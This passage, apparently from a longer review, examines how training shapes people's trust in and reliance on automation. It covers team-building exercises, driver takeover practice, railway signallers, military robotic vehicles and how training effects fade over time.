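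Shaw concludes that formal team building can improve how people work with autonomous agents by improving social interaction. The experiment supports the narrower claim that discussing goals and roles is better preparation than playing Tetris. Since every participant did one activity or the other, we can't tell how either compares with no exercise. The Tetris players might have done worse than people who went straight to the task, if a few rounds of a different game tired or distracted them.

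More importantly, an exercise in roles also teaches the task. In a game about defending an area from missiles, two partners who have agreed on who covers which part won't waste shots on the same missile or leave a gap because each assumed the other was watching it. Their scores could rise even if they felt no closer to each other. In the dairy, an operator who has agreed to watch the sensors while the agent controls the pumps will probably miss fewer faults, whatever she thinks of the agent.

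The drone team results give some support to this explanation. Coordination training helped teams handle the pilot's errors, although they ended up trusting the pilot less than the calibration teams did. In the first George Mason experiment, trust rose but performance stayed the same. Higher trust and better performance did not occur together in either case, so much of what the formal exercise achieved may have come from better coordination, with higher trust as a side effect.

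An exercise with no task content would help isolate the social part, and the Air Force had already funded something close to one. Rivers, Lohani and colleagues (2016), in *THE TRUST PROJECT*, randomly assigned 66 people to one of two conversations with a simulated robot. In one, the robot engaged them in a social and emotional dialogue meant to build a team. In the other, about as long, it kept to information. Each person then worked with the robot on two problems. In one, the person ranked ten items by their usefulness after an emergency landing on the moon, discussed them with the robot, and could then revise the ranking. Rivers and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the robot's answers.

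They report a closer link between trust and reliance, not a general rise in either. People who trusted the robot more also relied on it more after the social conversation (standardised coefficient 0.60, p = .01), but trust and reliance were unrelated after the informational one (0.004, p = .99). The difference between the two groups was just short of significance (p = .06), and the analysis included only 40 people, based on its degrees of freedom.

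If the finding holds up, social exercises may make operators' behaviour depend more on how much they trust the machine. That would make misplaced trust more harmful as well as making well-placed trust more useful, so these exercises would be safest after operators have learned what the machine can do.

The moon task can't show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate. The researchers generated the robot's ranking from the participant's own, so if she ranked an item first, the robot ranked it fourth. This kept the amount of disagreement the same for everyone, but the robot's advice didn't depend on which items were useful. A participant who moved towards the robot's ranking may have been agreeable, and may have made a good ranking worse.

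Friendliness may also change what people believe about a machine's abilities. Participants who thought that physiological sensors helped the robot connect with and support them trusted and followed it more. Those who had the social conversation were somewhat more likely to think this, although the difference again just missed significance (p = .06). A conversation about feelings gives people little evidence about whether sensors work. The dairy operator could make a similar mistake if a friendly introduction led her to think that the agent understood the plant better than it did.

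### How to tell whether the exercise calibrates trust

None of the reports on team building describes varying the partner's reliability. This is a serious gap, because with only one level of reliability, researchers can't tell whether an exercise makes people sensitive to their partner's quality or simply fonder of their partner. Nobody appears to have repeated the formal exercise with both good and bad partners.

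In another experiment in Shaw's project, thirty participants each commanded four drones against enemy aircraft heading for a no-fly zone, while an autonomous partner commanded four more. The participant and the partner each had an area to defend, but the participant could also intervene in the partner's area, a choice the Arizona State teams lacked. Shaw counted interventions as a behavioural sign of low trust.

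The researchers gave each participant $50 and varied how much a participant could lose for a poor score. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often than those who could lose $10. They also let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw suggests that when stakes are high, operators may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

The points system allows us to check when an intervention was worthwhile. A participant earned 50 points if the partner destroyed a red enemy in its own area, earned 30 if she destroyed it there herself, and lost 30 if it got through. If the partner would stop such an enemy with probability q, and she would certainly stop it, then leaving it alone is the better choice when

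$$50q - 30(1 - q) > 30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 0.75$$

Orange enemies were worth half as much in every case, so the threshold is the same for them. The participant should leave the partner alone if it stops more than three-quarters of enemies and step in if it stops fewer, as long as stepping in doesn't leave her own area exposed. More enemies got through the partner's area than through the participant's, so some of the interventions that Shaw counts as under-reliance may have been sensible.

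A test of team building could use the same game with two partners, one that stops 90 per cent of enemies and one that stops 60 per cent. Some participants would do the formal exercise with their partner, some would read the same goals and roles alone, and some would do neither. If the exercise calibrates trust, participants who do it should intervene less with the better partner and more with the worse one. If it only builds goodwill, they should intervene less with both, and lose points with the worse one. Comparing the participants who only read with those who do neither would show how much of any benefit comes from knowing the plan.

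A warning like the one Johnson and colleagues gave could go through the same test. It should not simply make people intervene more, because they would lose points by doing so with the good partner. The most useful training might combine the two approaches by first agreeing who defends what, then explaining when the partner is likely to fail and who will take over when it does. The dairy supervisor could do this in an afternoon by having the operator agree to take over the pasteuriser whenever the agent requests the same reading twice. That is a work agreement in de Visser and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't depend on how she feels about the agent.

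## Hands-on practice by drivers and working operators

An agreement about when to take over helps only if the operator can take over when the time comes. The dairy operator may know that she should step in after the agent requests the same reading twice, but not know whether the pumps will stop or keep running when she does. She could learn that from a briefing, but practice also lets her see when the agent acts by itself, where it stops and how control returns to her, and find out whether she can work the controls in time.

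An operator could learn some of this on ordinary shifts, but in planned training, a trainer chooses which situations she meets and tells her afterwards what she got right. On the job, she meets only what happens to come up, so if the agent works well for months, she learns little about its limits. If she makes a bad decision that happens to turn out well, she may never be corrected. Field studies often cover only on-the-job experience, so most of the controlled evidence on planned practice comes from drivers.

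### Practising a takeover

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to keep a distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which steers. Even with both on, the driver has to watch the road all the time. A highly automated car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can do something else until she gets a warning to take over.

Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, compared ways of preparing people to use such cars. They divided 84 volunteers (average age 24) into four equal groups. One group had no preparation. The other three spent about an hour learning how the car worked, where its limits were, how overtrust and distrust affect drivers, and how to take over and hand back control. One of these groups read text and watched videos on a monitor. The other two wore virtual-reality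 headsets and practised takeovers, one with a handheld game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

Everyone then drove a simulator while a nature series played on a tablet. In each of three drives, a car blocked the lane, and participants had ten seconds' warning to take over.

| | No tour | Video | VR with game controller | VR with wheel and pedals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test before driving | 32% | 46% | 63% | 66% |
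| Time to take over, first blocked lane | 4.63 s | 3.72 s | 2.94 s | 2.83 s |

By the second blocked lane, the groups' reaction times no longer differed significantly. As with the staged failures in Berlin, practice mainly helped with the first event. The faster reactions may have had little practical value in this test, since even the unprepared group used less than half the available time on average.

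After the first takeover, the group that had practised with a wheel and pedals kept a steadier position in the lane than the other three groups. Practice with a game controller seems to have been enough to teach people to react quickly, but not to steer smoothly afterwards. The drawback of the more realistic controls was that 43 per cent of the group using them reported moderate or severe disorientation during the tour, compared with 19 per cent of the game controller group.

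Participants rated their trust after each drive. Trust rose from 3.73 to 5.18 in the unprepared group and from 4.13 to 5.39 in the video group. In the two VR groups, it was already higher after the first drive and then stayed about the same. By the end, trust did not differ significantly among the four groups.

Ebnali and colleagues describe the VR groups' steady trust as calibrated. As with the drone teams, steady trust isn't necessarily calibrated, but the other groups' ratings offer some support for this description. People who learned about the car only by driving it ended up trusting it about as much as the VR groups had from the start, so an hour of practice may have given people the level of trust they would have reached through experience.

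However, the car gave a warning before every takeover, so participants could trust it completely without penalty. A driver who has practised only with a car like this may expect a warning every time, and react late when another car fails without one. Takeovers also came far more often than they would on a real road, and Ebnali and colleagues acknowledge that participants had come to expect them.

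### Deciding when to switch the automation on

Drivers also have to decide whether the conditions suit the automation, and taking over quickly doesn't show that they can. Merriman, Revell and Plant, in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, tested 45 drivers on this decision in a simulator. A third received only a short description of what the automation could do. Another third read a nine-page owner's manual, which listed the road conditions that made the automation unreliable.

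The remaining drivers took an online course with the same content. They watched 20 clips of everyday driving, practised judging whether it was safe to switch on the automation in each, and received written feedback. They also learned an acronym, RUDPA, for the steps to follow: recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act.

In the test, each driver faced two situations where the automation was safe to use and three where it was not. In all five, the car announced that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to switch it on. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group did so, and the last row gives d′ calculated from those counts.

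| Road conditions | No training | Manual | Online course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway, countryside (safe) | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Clear motorway, busier traffic (safe) | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes (unsafe) | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris in the lane (unsafe) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare (unsafe) | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.71 |

Both kinds of training improved drivers' discrimination between safe and unsafe situations. Trained drivers switched the automation on in about a third of the unsafe situations, compared with nearly two-thirds for untrained drivers, and training did not significantly change how often they used it when it was safe. d′ was higher for the course than for the manual, but that gap rests on only a few decisions, and Merriman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

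Most of the improvement occurred in glare. Several drivers who switched the automation on in glare reasoned that if they could see, so could the automation. Training evidently corrected this belief in most cases, because it gave drivers information they could not have worked out from their own view of the road.

Training helped much less with potholes. Ten of the trained drivers switched the automation on, and none of them mentioned the damaged surface when explaining why, so they may not have noticed it. Drivers who know that potholes make the automation unreliable can still switch it on if they don't see them, so they may need practice at looking for potholes as well as a rule about them. Most of the drivers who made the wrong choice with the debris had seen the first obstacle, but thought the road was safe once they had passed it.

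General trust did not change along with these decisions. Drivers' scores on a 35-item questionnaire rose by 3.6 points in the untrained group and fell by 1.5 points in the manual group and 0.3 in the course group, but the differences were not significant (p = .575). Training made drivers' use of the automation depend more on the situation, which a total trust score could easily fail to show.

The manual's success challenges the assumption that practice must be better than reading, but few owners read a manual under the conditions of this study. The researchers set aside 45 minutes for it, reminded people who finished early to look at it again, and tested them the same day. Carmakers' manuals may also be worse than the one in the study. Zhang and five co-authors (2025) reviewed several and found that they described cruise control and lane-keeping functions inconsistently.

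### Manuals, demonstrations and practice compared

*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, reviewed experiments on cars whose drivers must keep watching the road. The teaching method often made little difference. For example, Singer and Jenness taught the same material through a manual, a video or a demonstration on the road. Drivers found the demonstration most useful, but it did not clearly teach them more about the system's limits. Drivers who had seen the demonstration later spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals when they drove the car. Seeing the system work may have made them more willing to rely on it without teaching them when they shouldn't.

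How trainers described the system had a larger effect. Singer and Jenness described the same system optimistically to some drivers, as "AutonoDrive", and more realistically to others, as "DriveAssist". The first group expected the car to handle more situations that were beyond its abilities and took their hands off the wheel for longer, although both groups had learned about its limitations. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, training that played down a system's limits raised drivers' trust. These drivers looked at the road less and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the way.

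Knowing the limits doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Victor and colleagues gave drivers classroom training on a car's limitations and reminded them on the test track to watch the road and hold the wheel. When the drivers met a stationary inflatable car that the automation couldn't handle, 30 per cent still failed to take over in time. Many of these said afterwards that they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it.

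Drivers also seem to need practice to use an explanation of what causes those limits. Boelhouwer and colleagues taught drivers how the car's sensors worked and how far they reached, but these drivers were no better at judging when to take over than drivers who were told nothing about the system. DeGuzman attributes this to the difficulty of remembering and applying the explanation while the traffic was changing. The dairy operator, who has a minute or more to think about a diagnosis, might make better use of an explanation than a driver.

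In principle, simulator practice should help drivers turn knowledge into quick decisions, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Krampell and colleagues compared a manual alone with a manual plus videos and simulator exercises. The combined training reduced drivers' overconfidence in their knowledge and increased how often they said they would take over where the car needed help. The researchers didn't test what the drivers would actually do.

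The AAA Foundation (2025), which studies road safety, compared driving decisions after different kinds of training. None significantly improved drivers' decisions to switch the systems off where they would be unreliable. Training in the car seemed to help most in situations like those the driver had practised, while video seemed to help across a wider range, but these findings were inconclusive. If these findings hold up, trainers face a trade-off. Practising a situation takes longer than watching a video clip of it, so trainers who use practice can cover fewer situations and have to choose them well.

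Practice in a real car is also hard to arrange safely. When the AAA Foundation (2026) tried out interactive lessons that drivers followed on the road, the researchers chose a fixed route with little traffic and started each lesson only at points they considered safe. They measured whether drivers engaged with the lessons but did not test whether the lessons worked.

### Teaching the driver's job instead of the car's limits

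Pilots faced a similar problem when airlines introduced cockpit automation. DeGuzman describes how Casner and Hutchins compared the two cases in 2019. The airlines first added pages to pilots' manuals, but there was too much to remember and pilots seldom looked it up. Casner and Hutchins drew on later experience with pilot training to propose 26 things that drivers should know before using a partially automated car. Some are about the automation, such as its functions and how they work. Others are about the driver, who will find it hard to stay alert and is likely to overestimate her abilities. The rest are about the changed task, in which the car cannot drive itself and the driver is responsible for whatever happens.

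Drivers do not have to take such a course, and DeGuzman doubted that many would sit through a long one. She and her supervisor, Birsen Donmez, therefore tested a short video that focused on the driver's responsibility and left out most of the systems' limitations. Its message was that the systems can fail, so drivers must always pay attention and should never expect the systems to make an evasive manoeuvre.

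In an online experiment with 62 drivers, this video and one about limitations had similar effects on most measures. The significant differences pointed to drawbacks of the video about limitations. Interviews also suggested that it could discourage people who had never tried the systems from using them. Course designers may want that effect if the systems are dangerous, but it is under-reliance if drivers would be safer with them.

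The clearer result came from a simulator study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), in which the car monitored drivers' attention and reminded them to look at the road. Compared with no training, the video about responsibility reduced long glances at a distracting task and led drivers to take over sooner when a potential conflict arose. The video about limitations had no such benefit. Drivers benefited more from training when they met events it had covered.

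This conflicts less than it seems to with Cohen's view that training should teach people to recognise the conditions in which an aid fails, because checking interferes much less with a driver's work than with the dairy operator's. The driver has to watch the road anyway, so she can sensibly respond to the mere possibility of failure by watching all the time. The dairy operator can't check every diagnosis, so after a lesson about responsibility she would still need to know which ones to check.

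### What drivers learn from ordinary driving

Most drivers get no planned practice and learn by using the car. DeGuzman surveyed people in the United States and Canada and found that owners of cars with these systems trusted the systems more than people who had never used them, but did not appear to understand their limits better. Among people without experience, those who knew better what adaptive cruise control could and couldn't do trusted it less. She found no significant link between this knowledge and trust among the 94 owners.

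Experience may lower trust in some cases. Owners who used cruise control on most drives tended to trust it less than those who used it less often, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .054). DeGuzman suggests that frequent users see more unexpected behaviour. A survey can't establish this, since people who already trusted the systems may have been more likely to buy them. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review published by the British government, reports that drivers' trust depends on the type of technology, its reliability and the driving conditions. It also reports that drivers overestimate what the systems can do.

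Learning from experience is slow as well as uneven. In a study by Carney and colleagues, drivers who had used cruise control for six months took over faster in a simulator than people with neither experience nor training, but more slowly than people with manual-based training and no experience. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* therefore advises new owners to ask for hands-on training at the dealership as well as practising safely on the road.

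### Signallers who work with automation every day

Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret. Employers usually train everyone who will use a system, so researchers seldom have an untrained group for comparison. Engineers may also improve the system during the study, and managers may change the rules for using it. Either change could alter how often operators override the system, regardless of training. The advantage of field studies is that the participants are experienced, have time to get to know the system, and are responsible for the results.

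Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who had each used Automatic Route Setting for at least five years. The system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first, but does not show in advance which route it will choose. A signaller can switch it off, block it on one section of track, or set a route before it does. The researchers recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system.

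On average, signallers spent 9 per cent of their time intervening (range 1 to 19 per cent). Those who intervened least compared with others at the same workstation trusted the system more and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ between signallers who intervened often and those who seldom did. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work than reliability and competence, which laboratory researchers have concentrated on.

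Reliability may have mattered less here partly because it hardly varied. Everyone used the same dependable system, so reliability couldn't explain why one signaller intervened more than another. In the laboratory, researchers often vary reliability deliberately, so it can have an effect. The two kinds of study may therefore be consistent.

The statistical evidence is also modest. The main comparison was between eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three types of activity, the researchers made at least 57 comparisons, and about three would have reached significance by chance if there were no real differences. They found nine, which is more than chance would usually produce, though signallers' answers to similar statements are probably correlated. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when trains were running smoothly,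 intervened much more on one day than the other, so a single observation may be a poor guide to a person's habits.

The study also does not show that training signallers to understand the system would improve their reliance on it. Balfe and colleagues did not manipulate signallers' understanding, and those who left the system alone may have become confident that they understood it because they saw few problems. The researchers treat interventions as disuse, but they had no record of whether each one was necessary, and a signaller who stepped in early might have prevented a delay.

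The signallers' trust did seem to depend on the situation. They agreed that the system performed well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. The researchers suggest that signallers learn when to rely on the system and when to take more control. Trainers could try to teach this directly by having new signallers predict the system's next route in a simulator and, when they are wrong, explaining why it set a different one.

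Signallers who found the system easy to understand also spent more time on things unrelated to signalling, such as talking or reading. They may have been complacent, or they may have known when they could safely look away. No signaller left his workstation for more than three minutes, but the study had no standard for how much monitoring the job needed, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

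### Soldiers and pilots with new systems

Soldiers in a 2020 US Army exercise in Colorado mostly didn't use the automation they had practised with. They did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers from one platoon, who had trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles. Eight operated armed robotic vehicles by remote control or with the help of automation, and four operated the armoured vehicles that accompanied them.

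Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700 in live firing, and the least experienced crew scored 299. The soldiers did so much by hand that these scores are weak evidence about the automation. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers rated the robotic vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Brewer and colleagues did not compare these ratings with any from before the training, so we can't tell whether the training raised or lowered trust.

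The soldiers may have been right to keep control. The vehicles were early in development and had technical faults, and for safety reasons they could travel only at limited speeds in autonomous mode. Training that persuaded the soldiers to use this mode more might have made their reliance less appropriate. Brewer and colleagues expect trust to improve as the vehicles do. If it did, a second exercise after further training would not show whether the training or the improved vehicles had raised trust.

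Soldiers may also have learned distrust from each other. The gunners thought the automated driving was poor, although they did not use it themselves, and the researchers suspect that the drivers influenced them. Even when each person gets good practice, a sceptical colleague could undo much of the benefit.

Balfe and colleagues report that test pilots gave more specific reasons for trusting or distrusting a prototype collision-avoidance system: its false alarms, its performance, its transparency, and their familiarity with the manoeuvre. Practice can provide that familiarity, and a pilot who has felt an automatic manoeuvre at a safe height may be less alarmed by it near the ground. But the study did not examine how trust affected the way pilots used the system, so it doesn't show whether such practice would stop them from overriding it.

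Employers could produce better evidence without denying anyone training. A railway could train staff at a randomly chosen half of its signalling centres this year and at the rest next year, keeping the software and rules the same in both groups. Researchers could then compare the two groups before the second was trained. Experts who didn't know which staff had been trained could judge which interventions were needed.

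## How long the effects last

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions measure trust and reliance in a single session, immediately after the intervention, so they can't show whether its effects last. The drone teams, for example, did all their training and testing in one day. Similarly, if the railway tested its signallers on the last day of the course, it would learn little about how they would work six months later.

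The effects of training can last in some ways and not in others. Suppose our dairy operator is checking the aid's sensor diagnoses by the end of her training session. If she then goes on holiday for two weeks, she may forget some of what she learned. Retention is how much of the effect remains after such a delay. If she goes straight back to work instead, she may see 200 correct diagnoses and stop checking because the aid seems reliable. This is called washout, and it happens when later experience with the system replaces the effect of training. She might also keep checking sensor diagnoses for years but miss a kind of failure the course didn't cover, or misjudge the aid after an update changes where it goes wrong.

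These possibilities need separate tests. Retesting operators after a month of normal work doesn't distinguish forgetting from washout. Researchers also need to test failures that weren't used in training to find out whether the lesson carries over to them.

### A week between training and test

In the most direct test of whether the effects last, 45 people supervised a simulated process plant whose automation detected, diagnosed and repaired faults. They trained for three and a half hours. For one group the automation always worked, for another it detected faults but was prone to misdiagnose them, and for the third it was prone to miss them. A week later, all three groups took a three-hour test in which the automation missed some faults and misdiagnosed others.

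The different kinds of practice had given the groups different levels of trust, and these differences disappeared during the test. This suggests that the differences lasted through a week without use but disappeared within three hours of shared experience. Good calibration also required the groups to converge, because they all supervised the same automation in the test. If they had kept their different levels of trust, most of them would have trusted it too much or too little.

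More worryingly, people who had trained with automation that tended to miss faults showed very strong automation bias when it gave them a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors from automation bias than missed faults did.

Bahner and colleagues had found a similar limit when they tested trainees without a week's delay. Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect trainees from its wrong diagnoses. Practice with misses might even make wrong diagnoses more persuasive. If an aid misses some faults but is right whenever it displays a diagnosis, a trainee can reasonably conclude that its diagnoses are safe to accept. Training with only missed faults may therefore leave trainees with this false belief for at least a week.

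With only 45 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in errors, and a week is short compared with the months or years that an operator may wait for a real failure. The training may also still have been affecting behaviour after trust converged. In the Berlin experiments, an early failure seemed to affect checking for longer than it affected trust.

### Why experience replaces training

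A simple model shows how washout could happen. It is an illustration, and a step-by-step version of the equation that Lee and Moray's work suggested. After each use of the automation, the operator moves her trust part of the way towards what she has just seen:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} + a\,(O - T_{\text{old}})$$

Trust T runs from 0 to 1. The outcome O is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a is the share of the distance that she moves each time. Suppose one course leaves its trainees with trust of 0.90 and another leaves its trainees with 0.60, and both groups then see the same outcomes. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes O, so the gap G between them after n interactions is

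$$G_n = G_0\,(1 - a)^n$$

If a is 0.1, the gap of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.105 after 10 interactions and 0.036 after 20. It shrinks at the same rate whether the automation works well or badly, because the operators being compared have the same experience with it. For an operator who sees 50 diagnoses in a shift, nearly all of the gap would disappear on her first day back.

In the model, both groups keep getting evidence, but an operator who distrusts a controller may seldom use it. If she never uses it, her trust stays at 0.60 however good the controller is. If she uses it one time in ten, she needs ten times as many opportunities to catch up. A course that makes operators too suspicious could therefore have a harmful effect that lasts a very long time.

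Too much trust can also be self-sustaining, because an operator who never checks the aid may miss errors that have no obvious consequences. She will count each missed error as a success, and her trust will rise when it should have fallen.

Operators who stop using a system can also distort measurements of trust over time. If the most distrustful operators leave, average trust among the rest rises even if nobody has changed their mind. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used one of four designs of a decision aid in their own work. Trust, reliance and the proportion of drivers who kept using the aid all differed between designs. Researchers who follow operators for months need to keep measuring those who stop using the system, or at least count them.

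### How far one success or failure moves trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured the individual steps the model describes. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then gave them 40 trials in which they had to pick out a picture they had seen before. In each trial, the participant chose an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

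| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, but the simple model produces the same imbalance without weighting failures more heavily. When trust is at 75, it can fall 75 points but rise only 25, so a failure moves it three times as far as a success. At 95, a failure would move it 19 times as far. This might partly explain why Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures affected trust more strongly than correct recommendations did.

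If average trust was around 75, the changes in the table imply that a was between about 0.05 and 0.08. At 0.05, the gap of 0.30 would shrink to 0.18 after 10 interactions, 0.11 after 20 and 0.04 after 40. The gap would close more slowly than in the first illustration, but still in a very short time compared with a working life.

The match is only approximate. Under the model, people with less reliable aids, whose trust ended lower, should have lost less trust at each failure, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. A trust rating of 75 also doesn't mean the participant expects the aid to be right 75 per cent of the time.

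The table also shows that, after the same wrong advice, people whose first answer had been right lost more trust if they switched to the wrong answer than if they kept their own. Right advice raised trust more when people's first answer had been wrong. Two operators who see the same diagnoses may therefore change their trust by different amounts because one is better at the job. An operator who has learned in training to catch wrong diagnoses may also lose less trust in the aid after each one, since it does her less harm, and her trust may then drift above that of a colleague who followed them.

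### Recovery after a malfunction

Two driving-simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 people, measured trust before and after a malfunction. The car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles, and participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. Partway through, the car malfunctioned for some participants, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

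In the first experiment, all participants experienced a malfunction during practice, but nobody explained it to them. In the second, some participants neither practised nor received an explanation. The others experienced a malfunction during practice and learned that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors.

| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
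|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without explanation (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice with explanation (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after the malfunction in the first two groups, and one successful manoeuvre restored it. The simple model can't reproduce this with a single value of a. In the first group, it needs a value of about 0.13 to match the fall and about 0.35 to match the recovery. The recovery may have been quick because the car handled the malfunction safely, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that people partly forgive failures that do no harm.

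The third group's trust hardly fell. The explanation they received was probably the reason, because the first group had also experienced a malfunction during practice and still lost trust. However, this comparison is across two experiments with slightly different procedures, and the groups were small.

By the end of each experiment, trust did not differ significantly between unprepared drivers who had experienced a malfunction and those who had not. In the second experiment, preparation affected how drivers reacted to the malfunction, but their final trust was nearly the same with preparation (5.90) as without it (5.96). Measuring trust only at the end would therefore have missed the effect of preparation.

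Trust doesn't always recover so quickly. Late in the first experiment, the car issued a second takeover request. Average trust fell from 5.99 to 5.80 in the group that had experienced the malfunction and from 5.72 to 5.12 in the group that had not. Trust fell slightly further in both groups after the car resumed control, and the experiment ended there.

*How Can I Trust You?*, another driving experiment, found that trust among 20 drivers fell after the first automation failure but was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. These results suggest that if a trainer stages a failure only to lower trust, a few minutes of good performance by the automation could reverse the effect.

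### Drivers followed for weeks and months

Longer studies of drivers show that what people learn about a system beforehand still matters after weeks of using it. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis on adaptive cruise control, describes a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times within six weeks. All of them had the same system, but one group had read an accurate description of it, another had read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third had read about extra problems that never occurred.

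The drivers' beliefs about the system became more alike as they used it, as the model predicts. Trust fit the model less closely. It grew steadily among accurately informed drivers and among those who had read about too many problems, although the latter group's trust started lower. It fell steadily among drivers given the idealised description and did not recover.

These groups drove with identical systems, so their trust should have converged. One explanation is that they interpreted the same event differently. A driver who knows that the system can't detect a certain vehicle may consider it normal when the system fails to brake, whereas a driver who doesn't know this sees a malfunction. In the model's terms, O is different for the two drivers. A briefing could therefore have a lasting effect by changing how an operator interprets later failures, even if any immediate change in her trust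 fades.

The drivers' attention changed as well. While driving, they worked on a visual task that they could slow down or stop when they expected trouble. Accurately informed drivers worked on the task less in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description began to cut back only after they had experienced each problem once. Those who had read about non-existent problems were already less alert to them by the second drive.

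Drivers forgot real problems as well as ones that did not exist. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times over two months. The drivers' trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards. But they tended to forget limitations that they had read about and not encountered.

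Drivers can't tell from ordinary driving whether a warning is false or is true but about something rare. If a problem occurs on one drive in 200, there is about a 95 per cent chance of not seeing it in ten drives. Ten drives without the problem are therefore almost no evidence that the warning is wrong, but drivers seem to forget it anyway. This is a particular difficulty for trust training, because rare failures are the ones operators most need to learn about in advance.

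*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Of the 39 drivers recruited, 37 completed the study. Six times over six months, the drivers took the same test on how the system works and what it can't do, and rated their confidence in each answer.

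| | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about functions | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about limitations | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in the answers | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

Knowledge of the limitations rose by about eight percentage points, which was not quite significant (p = .07), and nearly all of that rise came in the first two months. Confidence rose by 14 points (p < .001) and was still rising at the end. After six months, drivers still got about a third of the questions about limitations wrong, but they were more confident in their answers.

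Carney and colleagues sorted the drivers into four groups by their final results. The largest group had 12 people, who averaged 67 per cent on the final test and 90 per cent for confidence. Since the first week, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points and their score had fallen by 3.6. Because of how the groups were formed, anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to end up in a group that seemed to have declined. The general rise in confidence doesn't depend on this sorting. Answering the same questions six times may also have taught the drivers something, so other owners might learn even less.

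The drivers then used a simulator, where they met situations the system couldn't handle. Carney and colleagues compared them with people from an earlier 78-driver study, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, some of whom had received training. The trained people scored higher than the six-month owners on the knowledge test and reacted significantly faster to a slow motorcycle that the system didn't detect, but not when the car ahead drifted to one side or there was a work zone in the lane.

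Carney, Gaspar and Horrey conclude in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that six months of use did not bring drivers up to the level of people who had received a short but extensive introduction. This is a good argument for training new owners, but it doesn't show that the effects of training would last. The earlier study had selected its participants partly by how much they already knew, so training was not the only difference between the groups. More importantly, the researchers compared six months of use with recent training. To measure retention, they would have had to test the trained people again after six months of driving such a car.

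Monitoring can decline while use stays the same. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, drivers used partial automation more than 70 per cent of the time, and this share changed little over six to eight weeks. But after six weeks of using the automation, they paid less attention to driving when it was on, at least on simpler roads. Records of use alone would not have shown this decline. Training would have to counteract it, but the study did not test whether a course could do so.

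### Refresher training

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* recommends periodic reminders, which could appear on the car's display, to keep drivers from forgetting the automation's limitations. It did not test the reminders. There appears to be no controlled test of refresher sessions in trust training, so trainers have no good evidence on how often to hold them or what to include.

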